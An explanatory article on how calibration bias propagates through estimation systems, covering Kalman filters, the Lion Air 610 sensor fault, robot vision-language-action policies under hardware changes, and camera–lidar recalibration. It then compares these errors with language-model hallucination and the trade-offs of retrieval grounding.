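Robot arms work at short range, but they often must be accurate to within a centimetre or less. In *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that real robot datasets contain reliable positions for the gripper (the robot's hand), but that the cameras are often poorly calibrated. They considered training a model to predict the gripper's movements as measured from the camera, but the calibration error would then grow with the distance between the camera and the gripper. That distance is usually longer than the movement, so the error could be larger than the movement the model was meant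 to learn. They therefore removed the part of the calculation that depends on this distance.

### What a Kalman filter does with a bias

Robots and vehicles usually combine many readings over time, often with a Kalman filter. The filter keeps a running estimate of a quantity and the estimate's variance, a measure of uncertainty equal to the standard deviation squared. For a single quantity that should stay constant, such as the weight on a shelf, the filter works as follows.

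1. Start with an estimate x and its variance P.
2. Predict the next value. If nothing should have changed, x stays the same. If the quantity may have changed a little, increase P.
3. Take a reading z, whose noise has variance R, and calculate the gain K = P/(P + R).
4. Move the estimate part of the way towards the reading: new x = x + K(z − x).
5. Reduce the variance: new P = (1 − K)P. Then return to step 2.

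The gain determines how far each reading moves the estimate. It is close to 1 when the estimate is much less certain than the reading, and close to 0 when the estimate is much more certain.

Suppose the true value is again 10 and the bias 0.5, and the filter starts with x = 9, P = 1 and R = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every reading be exactly 10.5. The first gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the estimate moves to 9 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 9.75 and the variance falls to 0.5. The second gain is 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3, which moves the estimate to 10. Further readings move it away from the true value.

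| Readings so far | Estimate | Actual error | Standard deviation reported by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 10.35 | +0.35 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 10.49 | +0.49 | 0.10 |
| 999 | 10.50 | +0.50 | 0.03 |

The estimate settles at the true value plus the bias, while the reported uncertainty shrinks towards zero. After 999 readings, the error is about 16 times the reported standard deviation. If the filter allows for small changes in step 2, the uncertainty eventually stops shrinking, but the estimate still settles around 10.5.

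Engineers often check a filter by monitoring z − x, the difference between each reading and the prediction. These differences average zero when the filter is working correctly. They also average zero here once the estimate has settled, so the check doesn't reveal the bias.

### One, two or three sensors

A better filter would not remove the bias, because a true value of 10 with a bias of 0.5 produces exactly the same readings, noise included, as a true value of 10.5 with no bias. Engineers can add the bias to the filter as a second unknown, but readings from one sensor measuring a constant quantity determine only the sum of the true value and the bias. To separate them, the system needs other information, such as a reading taken when the shelf was known to be empty.

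A second sensor can help reveal a calibration error, but if one sensor reads 10.5 and the other 10.0, the disagreement doesn't show which to trust. Their average, 10.25, is still wrong if the true value is 10. The system also needs a tolerance wide enough to ignore noise, so it will miss any bias smaller than that tolerance.

With three sensors, the system can use the median (the middle value). If the sensors read 10.0, 10.1 and 12.0, the median is 10.1, whereas the average is 10.7. If only one sensor is faulty, the median always lies within the range of the other two readings, however large the error.

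A vote fails when two sensors are wrong in the same direction. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being faulty in a given month, and their faults are independent. The chance that at least two of the three are faulty is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

If there is also a 0.1% chance that a shared cause, such as heat, ice or a wrong reference weight, gives two or more sensors the same bias, the total rises to about 0.13%, more than four times as high. Adding more sensors of the same type from the same workshop would do little to reduce the risk from shared causes. A different type of sensor, or one calibrated separately, would help more.

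### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A calibration error contributed to the crash, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had a vane sensor on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Inside each sensor, two devices called resolvers independently measure the vane's position.

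The sensor on the left side came from another aircraft. In 2017 Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, replaced the sensor's worn vane and recalibrated the sensor. The shop used an instrument with a "relative" setting, which subtracts a stored offset from every measurement. Investigators showed that leaving the instrument on this setting could give both resolvers the same bias. The final test would not detect the error because it used the same instrument with the same offset. In the demonstration, a sensor with a 25° bias passed. KNKT concluded that the shop had most likely miscalibrated the sensor but could not confirm that the setting was the cause.

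Lion Air installed this sensor the day before the crash because the previous one had an obvious fault. A broken connection stopped one of the old sensor's resolvers from working below about 60°C, and warning flags replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. The replacement got rid of the flags, but it read about 21° too high, a less obvious fault that the airline didn't know about.

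A test after installation should have caught the error. An engineer moves the vane to three known positions and compares them with the angles shown by a computer on the aircraft. When investigators tried this with a sensor that had a bias of about 33°, the computer showed −31.9° at the centre position, where the reading should be within 5° of zero. The engineer who installed the Lion Air sensor said the test had been satisfactory but had not recorded the results, and provided photographs of a test on a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer had performed the test properly.

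The error spread to other instruments because the aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to calculate speed and altitude. Shortly after take-off, the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173. Half a minute later, the displays showed altitudes of 340 and 570 feet. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight. The pilots received several alerts, but none identified the sensor as the cause.

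The aircraft already had the information needed to detect the fault. Boeing had intended the display to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. But the software showed it only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered this mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

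The most serious effect was on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used conventional software rather than a learned model. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on only one of the two sensors.

1. The left sensor gave a falsely high angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down.
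2. The captain used a switch on the control column to bring the nose back up.
3. Releasing the switch reset MCAS. As the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explained in its review of the aircraft, the system would push the nose down again after five seconds if the reading was still too high.

The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before asking the first officer to take over. The first officer's corrections were too short to cancel the effect of MCAS, and the aircraft went into a steep dive.

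Early in the flight, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude to check the displays. But the controller's screen showed the altitude the aircraft itself was transmitting, so the answer was not independent evidence. The controller did not know this was a problem either, and the reply may have made the faulty altitude seem more reliable.

The same aircraft had flown safely to Jakarta the evening before with the same sensor error. The captain compared the instruments and concluded that those on the captain's side were wrong. After MCAS activated 12 times, the crew used the cut-off switches to turn off the stabilizer's electric motor and adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. In the written report, the captain mentioned the disagreements in speed and altitude, but not the stall warning or the use of the cut-off switches. Engineers in Jakarta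 therefore worked on other parts and released the aircraft for the next flight.

KNKT lists nine contributing factors without ranking them. They include the repair, the installation test, the missing alert and the incomplete report, as well as the design's reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond. Pilots had no information about MCAS in their manuals or training, and the crew of flight 610 did not coordinate well under a heavy workload. The sensor error set off the sequence, but a different design, better information or a different response might have prevented the crash.

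After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the FAA grounded the aircraft and required changes before it could fly again. MCAS now compares both sensors and, according to KNKT, does not activate if their readings differ by 5.5° or more. The comparison doesn't identify which sensor is wrong, so MCAS stops acting on either. It also activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer far enough to make the pilots lose control.

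The comparison would still miss a smaller bias, or one that affected both sensors equally. The FAA also addressed the source of the error. The sensor's repair manual now includes a final independent check for bias, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before returning it to service.

### Glucose sensors that read too low

In November 2025 the medical device company Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors, which people with diabetes wear to monitor their blood sugar, were giving falsely low glucose readings. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, low readings over a long period could lead users to eat too many carbohydrates, or to skip or delay insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The warning covered about 3 million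 sensors, and none of the deaths were in the United States, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*.

The FDA notice advises users to interpret readings by looking at trends and several readings in a row. This helps with noise, but a sensor that always reads too low can show the right trend at the wrong level. The notice also advises users to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. A meter provides a separate measurement, but the sensors are meant to replace most blood tests, so a user who sees a plausible number and feels well may have no reason to check it.

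## Robots and driving systems with miscalibrated hardware

MCAS followed fixed rules, so engineers could work out how it would respond to a false reading. Learned robot controllers are harder to predict because training determines how much they rely on each sensor. To measure that reliance, researchers alter one part of the hardware and count how often the robot still completes its task.

### What a robot policy receives

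A robot policy is a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. The current kind is the vision-language-action model, which is trained first on images and text and then on recorded demonstrations. It usually receives images from a fixed camera overlooking the table, and often from a second camera on the robot's wrist. Many policies also receive the arm's reported position, which software calculates from joint sensors. The policy returns a short series of movements, and a separate controller drives the motors.

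Most policies learn from demonstrations which way to move when an object appears at a certain point in the image, without receiving the camera-to-arm calibration. If someone moves the camera, the learned relation becomes wrong, even though no stored value has changed.

### Eleven hardware changes

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine policies on a standard set of tabletop tasks with a simulated robot arm. It kept the tasks the same and changed one property of the hardware at a time, in 11 ways and at five severities. The policies made 500 attempts under each condition, for a total of 881,500 episodes.

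Eight of the policies attempted all four groups of tasks. Their average success rate was 93.2% with unaltered hardware. As severity increased over five levels, it fell to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9%. The table shows the results at the middle severity.

| What changed | Size of the change | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera's position | 20° around the workspace, up to 1.2 times nearer or farther | 44.8 |
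| Fixed camera's angle | 10° | 59.6 |
| Position of the robot's base | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2 |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | 10° | 75.2 |
| Camera's field of view | 8° wider or narrower | 77.7 |
| Commands per second | 50 instead of 20 | 78.6 |
| Height of the table | 4 cm | 84.6 |
| Size of the gripper's pads | 15% | 84.6 |
| Wrist camera's mounting | 4° and 1 cm | 89.0 |
| Strength of each movement | 20% too strong or too weak | 90.8 |
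| Noise in the reported arm position | 1 cm and 2° | 93.1 |

Moving the fixed camera reduced success the most overall, but the ranking depends on how large the researchers made each change. At the fourth severity level, setting the control rate to 5 commands per second was worst, with 15.3% success. At the highest level, a 25° error in the camera-to-arm calibration led to slightly lower success (27.9%) than moving the camera by 50° (30.6%).

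Cui and colleagues found that a required object was out of view in only about 5% of the episodes with altered cameras, so lost visibility alone does not explain the policies' failures. In one group of tasks, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 23% of the time after the camera moved by 35°, although the objects were in view in every episode.

The severities do not come from measurements of real robots, so the averages can't be used to predict how often a warehouse robot would fail. Real faults can also occur together. A forklift that hits a workbench may move the camera, the table and the robot's base at once, and the benchmark did not include such combinations.

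### Faults that the picture doesn't show

Noise in the reported arm position hardly affected success. Three of the nine policies don't receive this position, and most of the others make little use of it, apparently because the camera images already show where the arm is. When Cui and colleagues fully corrupted the position reported to OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate on one group of tasks stayed at 97.0%.

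The controller, however, needs an accurate position. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.0% of 100 attempts with 2 cm of noise in the position reported to the policy, but in 47.0% with the same noise in the controller's own estimate. A faulty joint sensor would normally affect both, so the robot isn't safe from such a fault just because its policy ignores the report. The test used random noise, and a constant bias could have a different effect.

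The camera-to-arm error also leaves the first picture unchanged. The simulation rotated every movement, so a command to move straight ahead sent the hand slightly to one side. When the researchers replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added, the demonstrations succeeded about as often as they did without the fault, so a system with an accurate estimate of the rotation could have corrected for it.

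Extra training on varied scenes and camera views didn't help with camera-to-arm errors. OFT-Plus received this training but has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT. Averaged over the five severities, OFT-Plus succeeded 78.7% of the time with a moved camera, compared with 59.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. With a camera-to-arm error, OFT-Plus succeeded 66.3% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 67.3%. A test that altered only the cameras would have made OFT-Plus look much more robust in general than it is.

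X-VLA was almost unaffected by the camera-to-arm error, averaging 96.8% compared with 97.6% on unaltered hardware. It outputs the position the hand should reach, while the other policies output a change in position, such as "3 cm to the left". Suppose the hand is 20 cm from a cup and the fault rotates every movement by 10°. A 20 cm movement then ends 3.5 cm from the cup. If the controller still has the cup's position as its goal, it next moves 3.5 cm, again 10° off, and ends 0.6 cm away. A third movement ends 0.1 cm away. A policy that outputs changes has no fixed goal, so the error remains at least until it receives a new picture.

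This explanation is plausible but not proven, because X-VLA also differs from the other policies in its training. The simulated fault also left the goal correct. If software calculated the goal from a wrong camera record, the arm would move accurately to the wrong place. X-VLA succeeded only 29.5% of the time with a moved camera, and 5 cm of noise in the reported arm position lowered its success rate to 77.7%.

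### Acting on an old picture

The policies learned at 20 commands per second. At that rate, the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to request large movements. At 5 commands per second, the arm completes about 64% of each requested movement, so it overshoots. In one example, the same eight commands moved the hand 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm.

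Changing the control rate did more harm than Cui and colleagues had predicted, so they varied the time limit and the interval between pictures separately to find out why. At 5 commands per second, OpenVLA-OFT reached 10% of its normal success rate. Allowing four times as much time raised that to 21%, while taking new pictures at about the usual interval raised it to 80%. Most of its failures therefore came from acting on an outdated picture, much as a software agent may act on a stale tool result. For another policy, π0.5, which normally takes new pictures more often, extra time helped almost as much as more frequent pictures.

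A delay between command and movement was even more damaging. In a pilot test, a delay of 0.4 seconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. The researchers left this fault out of the benchmark because ordinary software can fix it by waiting until the arm has stopped and then taking a new picture. That works in these simulated scenes, where nothing else moves, but it might not work if the objects were on a conveyor belt.

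### Giving the policy the camera's position

Since moving a camera does so much harm, an obvious remedy is to tell the policy where the camera is. *G3VLA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the viewing direction to each part of the picture, along with the geometric relations between the cameras. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the recorded camera positions to combine any number of views into a fixed-size summary, which the policy receives alongside its usual pictures.

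Both methods helped when cameras moved and the system had their new positions. In simulation, moving the cameras cut π0.5's success rate from 48.9% to 32.9%, while VersaCamVLA, which builds on π0.5, fell only from 53.4% to 52.6%. On a real robot, with 60 attempts per condition, π0.5 fell from 41.7% to 13.3%, and VersaCamVLA scored 53.3% before the move and 58.3% after. With unfamiliar viewpoints in simulation, G3VLA raised the success rate from 80.6% to 87.0%, but its results on real robots varied with the task.

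The camera's recorded position is a grounding signal, and it can be wrong. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on the usual LIBERO tasks with two base policies. The table shows success rates.

| Calibration supplied to the policy | π0 (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 84.6 | 95.9 |
| Correct | 87.0 | 97.0 |
| Slightly wrong (up to 1 cm and 1°, with small lens errors) | 86.6 | 96.7 |
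| Random, after training on correct values | 79.2 | 90.6 |
| Random in both training and use | 83.8 | 94.6 |

Small calibration errors reduced VersaCamVLA's success rate by less than half a percentage point. Han and colleagues also tested larger errors, which they kept constant throughout each attempt, as a real bias would be. Success fell from 52.6% to 52.1% with typical errors of 2 cm and 2° along each axis, and to 50.4% with 5 cm and 5°. VersaCamVLA probably tolerates these errors partly because the policy still receives its usual camera images.

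Random calibration, by contrast, made both policies worse than if they had never received any. Suppose the calibration is correct with probability f and random otherwise. Adding it to π0 then pays only if

87.0f + 79.2(1 − f) > 84.6,

which means f must be above 69%. For π0.5 the threshold is 83%, because the original policy already does so well that correct calibration adds little. As with documents, a source has to be more reliable to be worth following when the model does well without it. The threshold may be lower for robots whose cameras often move, since correct calibration helps more there, but Peng and colleagues did not test random values under those conditions.

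The last row suggests that policies learn how far to rely on the signal. Training π0 with random calibration removed most of the harm but also all of the benefit. Training only on accurate values doesn't teach a policy to discount wrong ones. Training with errors of realistic size might be a better compromise, though neither study tested it.

### Estimating the camera's position from the picture

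A policy could avoid depending on a stored record of the camera's angle by working out the angle from the picture. CamVLA, which Li, Jiang and colleagues built in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), does this in three steps.

1. It predicts the hand's movement from the camera's point of view, such as "3 cm to the left in the picture".
2. It estimates the camera's angle relative to the robot.
3. It rotates the movement by that angle to get a command for the arm.

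An error in the camera's estimated location cancels out here because a movement is the difference between two positions, but an error in the estimated angle remains. Li and colleagues tested CamVLA on five household tasks with a real robot, moving the camera around the robot's base by up to 15°.

| Camera moved by | π0 success (%) | CamVLA success (%) | Error in CamVLA's estimated angle |
|---|---|---|---|
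| 0° | 63.3 | 79.0 | 2.5° |
| 5° | 53.3 | 68.0 | 4.7° |
| 10° | 39.3 | 55.3 | 6.0° |
| 15° | 16.0 | 29.3 | 9.4° |

CamVLA did better at every angle. Much of the gain may come from describing movements from the camera's point of view, which makes the task easier to learn. The estimate does not seem to be the main reason. A perfect calibration made before the move would have been wrong by 5°, 10° and 15°, so CamVLA's estimate was hardly better after the smallest move and removed less than half of the error after the others. CamVLA's lead over π0 was also about as large with an unmoved camera as with a moved one.

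When Li and colleagues added errors of 5° to the true camera angle in simulation, the success rate fell only from 64.0% to 58.7%. But they drew a new random error at each planning step, so the errors partly cancelled out over an attempt, unlike a constant bias.

### When a car's sensors disagree

Many self-driving systems combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) compared turning the lidar by an angle such as 3° with turning the camera by the same angle in the opposite direction, which produces the same misalignment between the two sensors. Four leading object detectors did much worse with the turned lidar but hardly worse with the turned camera.

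The detectors rely mainly on lidar to locate objects, so a lidar calibration error makes them misplace a car, possibly into the wrong lane at long range. The size of a calibration error therefore predicts its effect poorly unless one also knows how the system uses the sensor.

Software that recalibrates sensors while driving can spread an error from one sensor to another. It usually learns to adjust the lidar until it matches the camera. If the lidar is correct and the camera is off by 3°, the software turns the lidar data by 3°, so the two sensors agree but are both wrong. An error that had done little harm now also affects the sensor that matters most.

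### Detecting a miscalibrated sensor

In *Cal or No Cal?* (2025), Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues trained a network to detect when a lidar and a camera are misaligned, which vibration or temperature changes can cause. It classified about 99% of cases correctly, with no false alarms. However, the test left out borderline errors and used recorded drives to which the researchers had added errors like those used in training. The network missed 7–12% of lens errors, which its training had not included. It also can't identify which sensor has moved.

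FlowCalib checks the lidar's alignment against the car's own motion, without a second sensor. When the car drives straight ahead, a parked vehicle in front should appear to come straight towards it. If the lidar points slightly to one side, the parked vehicle seems to drift sideways. A network looks for such patterns in the apparent movement of stationary objects.

The network classified 81% of cases correctly on this harder task. It detected 90% of errors between 2° and 5° and about 80% of those between 0.5° and 2°. When the lidar was only tilted up or down, it detected just 23 of 93 errors, probably because a tilt shifts the whole scene uniformly. It also flagged 26% of correctly aligned lidars as misaligned.

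A false alarm rate that high would be a serious problem in ordinary driving. These studies did not measure how often lidars move in service. FlowCalib caught 87% of misaligned cases overall, so if 1 in 100 lidars were misaligned, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct, by the same calculation as for warnings about tool results.

Combining judgements over a longer drive could improve this, but only if the errors vary from moment to moment. If each alarm triggered an automatic recalibration, nearly all recalibrations would be done on sensors that were already correctly calibrated.

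### Corrections that make the error worse

Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested an automatic correction on camera–lidar alignment errors of different sizes. They added errors to 27 recorded drives and ran software that lines up edges in the camera's picture with sudden changes of distance in the lidar data. When the initial error was mild, averaging 1.25°, the correction increased it to 6.24° and made the recorded position about 25 cm worse. When the initial error averaged 7.52°, the correction left it nearly unchanged at 7.34°.

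The software scores each possible alignment and searches for the best one. In a sample of the mild cases, the true alignment scored better than the starting one 77% of the time. But in 93% of cases, the search found a wrong alignment with an even better score. Leaves, shadows and road markings create many edges in a picture that are unrelated to distance, and a wrong alignment can match them by chance.

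The software also produced a confidence score that could in principle have filtered out bad corrections. For mild errors, this score ranked a good correction above a bad one only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When Ma and Yan pooled mild and severe cases, the figure rose to 75%, above their threshold of 70%, but this was misleading because the score mostly reflected the size of the initial error rather than whether the correction had worked.

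Using 20 pictures at once reduced severe angle errors by 2.5° on average but increased the position error by 18 cm. Ma and Yan also started the software from a correct calibration, and it still made the calibration less accurate. Any developer can run this test before letting such software change a calibration.

Finally, they used the corrections in a program that estimates a car's path, where an error at one moment carries over to the next. Accepting every correction made the estimated path less accurate. They then tried a cautious rule that accepted a correction only if repeated calculations agreed and the result stayed consistent over time. On the 15 drives in the final test, the rule rejected every correction, so the car kept its original calibration and the estimated path was no less accurate than before.

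## How these errors compare with those of a model working from memory

A document or tool can make a language model's answer less accurate than one from memory, just as a bad correction can make a sensor less accurate. Answering from memory also produces errors, but they have different causes.

### Where errors from memory come from

A model working from memory may invent a fact, repeat a mistake from its training text, or give an answer that has become false since training ended. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, when the birthday is in autumn.

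Kalai and colleagues explain invented facts by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones that sound plausible. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. If m is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, then

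error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of those statements in its training text. Learning to predict text pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small because every true date has 364 false ones. That leaves 2m, and m is large because birthdays follow no pattern that would help a model recognise one it has never seen.

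For such facts, the theory predicts an error rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The reasoning comes from a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 were the only one of their species, about one in five of the next birds will probably belong to a new species. In the same way, many facts that appear only once suggest many others that never appear at all. The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

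error rate ≥ s₁ − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s₁ is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples. If s₁ is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound for birthdays is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%.

The bound applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Later training can teach it to decline, and a system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini scored slightly higher, although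 over three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a model should answer only when it is more than t sure, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points for t = 75%.

The theory doesn't explain errors about facts that have changed since training, because it assumes that true statements stay true. A chief executive's name may appear thousands of times in the training data, so the theory predicts few errors about it. Once that person leaves, all those mentions support the wrong answer. The model's memory is then stale, much like an old tool result, but the model can't refresh it with another read.

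### When a source improves the answer

Whether grounding reduces errors depends on how often the source is right. Let a be the model's accuracy from memory, g its accuracy with the right source, b its accuracy with a wrong one, and s the share of questions for which it receives the right source. Its average accuracy with grounding is sg + (1 − s)b. This is higher than a only if

s > (a − b)/(g − b).

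The same calculation gave the threshold for supplying camera positions to a robot policy. The table shows how the threshold varies across four invented cases.

| Kind of question | From memory, a (%) | Right source, g (%) | Wrong source, b (%) | Source must be right more than (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model often knows | 60 | 95 | 10 | 59 |
| Same, but the model often resists a wrong source | 60 | 95 | 50 | 22 |
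| Famous facts, and a wrong source always prevents a correct answer | 84 | 95 | 0 | 88 |
| Private or very recent facts | 5 | 95 | 0 | 5 |

Even an unreliable search is usually better than memory for a company's stock levels or yesterday's news. For well-known facts, the search has to be very good to beat memory, though it can be less reliable if the model can fall back on its own knowledge when the passages are poor.

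The third row resembles an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* that compared a small model's answers from memory with its answers from three passages.

| What the model received | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7 | 0 | 16.3 |
| Unaltered passages from the search | 77.6 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Accurate but irrelevant passages | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Retrieval reduced the number of both correct and wrong answers. If a correct answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, memory and retrieval score the same. If a wrong answer subtracts three points, retrieval leads 47 to 35 per hundred questions. A lawyer or doctor might therefore prefer retrieval, even though it gives fewer correct answers.

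The test is too narrow to support a general claim that retrieval lowers accuracy. It used one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and 37 different questions, mostly about subjects the model already knew. The instructions also differed between runs, because the model was told to answer only from the passages when it had them. The 77.6% includes questions for which the search missed the answer, so it can't be used as g in the formula.

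A larger test gives values for all three quantities. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions with no passages, with ten wrong passages, or with one right passage among nine wrong ones. Their figures imply that it answered about 40%, 11% and 86% of the questions correctly, respectively. By the formula, the search has to return a right passage for more than 39% of questions for the model to do better than it does from memory. If the model also gets credit for declining questions it couldn't have answered, the threshold falls to 24%, because the model declined more often with wrong passages.

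Commercial chatbots also did much better with web search in Suzgun and colleagues' news test. But news questions heavily favour search, since no model could have learned the answers in training.

Legal research is a harder case, because a model knows many laws and rulings from training but lawyers need the current ones. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases, using more than 200 questions. Depending on the tool, 17–33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support them, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database. One tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. These systems are old, and current tools may have different error rates. But the study showed that retrieval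 could reduce errors substantially and still leave too many for lawyers to rely on the answers unchecked.

Retrieval can also raise a model's average score while making many of its answers worse. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) compared a 10-billion-parameter model's answers with and without retrieval on three sets of 3,600 questions. Retrieval improved the average score on all three, but on HotpotQA it made the answer worse for more than 30% of questions. Some of those losses may be slight, because the scores measured how close an answer was in meaning to the correct one.

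Dado and colleagues then tried to predict when retrieval would help. Statistics about the question's words were useless. The best predictions came from a trained program that compared the question, the passages and the model's answers. Another program, which examined the model's internal state before it answered, did almost as well with less computation. Using retrieval only when a program predicted it would help gave better answers than using it for every question.

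### Confidence in wrong answers

Wrong sources would do less harm if they made models less confident. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested whether they do by asking four open models to state their confidence as a percentage after reading three passages from Wikipedia. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. For example, if a model states 90% confidence for 100 answers and only 50 are right, the gap is 40 points. Averaged over four sets of questions, the gap exceeded 40 points for every model.

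In a more controlled test, the researchers gave two of the models a correct passage, then added two passages that contradicted it. Accuracy fell, but the models' stated confidence stayed about the same. When the two added passages were unhelpful but not contradictory, stated confidence rose, even if the passages were irrelevant to the question.

Zhou and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about mixed passages. They had each model answer 16 times and took the share of matching answers as its confidence. They scored this confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

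| What the model received | English questions, Llama | Chinese questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten wrong passages | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One right and nine wrong passages | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Zhou and colleagues found that models' confidence matched their accuracy much better when they had ten passages, one of them right, than when they answered from memory. With the passages, the models were more often too cautious than too sure. This can be reconciled with *NOVA*, which compared mixed passages with a right passage alone. A right passage may improve the match a great deal, and wrong ones may then undo part of the improvement.

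The apparent effect of wrong passages also depends on how researchers measure confidence. When Zhou and colleagues asked Llama to state its confidence along with its answer, the Brier score was 0.445 from memory and 0.139 with ten wrong passages, so the passages seemed to help, although they did harm by the agreement measure. Both studies still found that models are often overconfident when the passages mislead them.

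In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was more certain of the wrong answers it gave after reading misleading text than of the correct answers it had given to the same questions from memory.

Models working from memory are overconfident too. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 that they would lose three points for a wrong answer on SimpleQA, and in another run nine. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Low confidence is therefore a poor way to spot either kind of error, although training can improve it. *NOVA* trained models on about 2,000 examples of judging passages before answering, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 10.9 percentage points on similar questions and by 8.0 on other kinds.

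### Errors that repeat

One common way to catch an invented fact is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. This works in the birthday example because the model had no basis for choosing one wrong date over another, so it gave three different ones.

A wrong document can remove the variation between a model's repeated answers. Suppose a model working from memory gives a wrong date 60% of the time, spread evenly over six dates. The chance that five answers all give the same wrong date is 6 × 0.1⁵, or 0.006%. Now suppose the search returns the same wrong document every time, and the model repeats its date 95% of the time. The chance of five identical wrong answers is then 0.95⁵, or 77%. A majority vote would almost always choose the wrong date, just as averaging many readings from a biased sensor preserves the bias.

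*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) reports a case in which a system was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search settled on Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby. The system gave this wrong answer in all five attempts.

Julka measured how common such errors are by running two kinds of retrieval five times per question. With ordinary vector search, 59% of the wrong answers were the same in all five attempts, compared with 42% for a system that searched a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). These percentages are upper limits on the share of errors caused by repeated bad retrieval, because a model may also repeat a wrong belief of its own, and some "wrong" answers may be correct answers to an ambiguous question.

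Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice without a source and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted. If not, the model declined to answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, one answer (%) | Wrong, one answer (%) | Correct after the check (%) | Wrong after the check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
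| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
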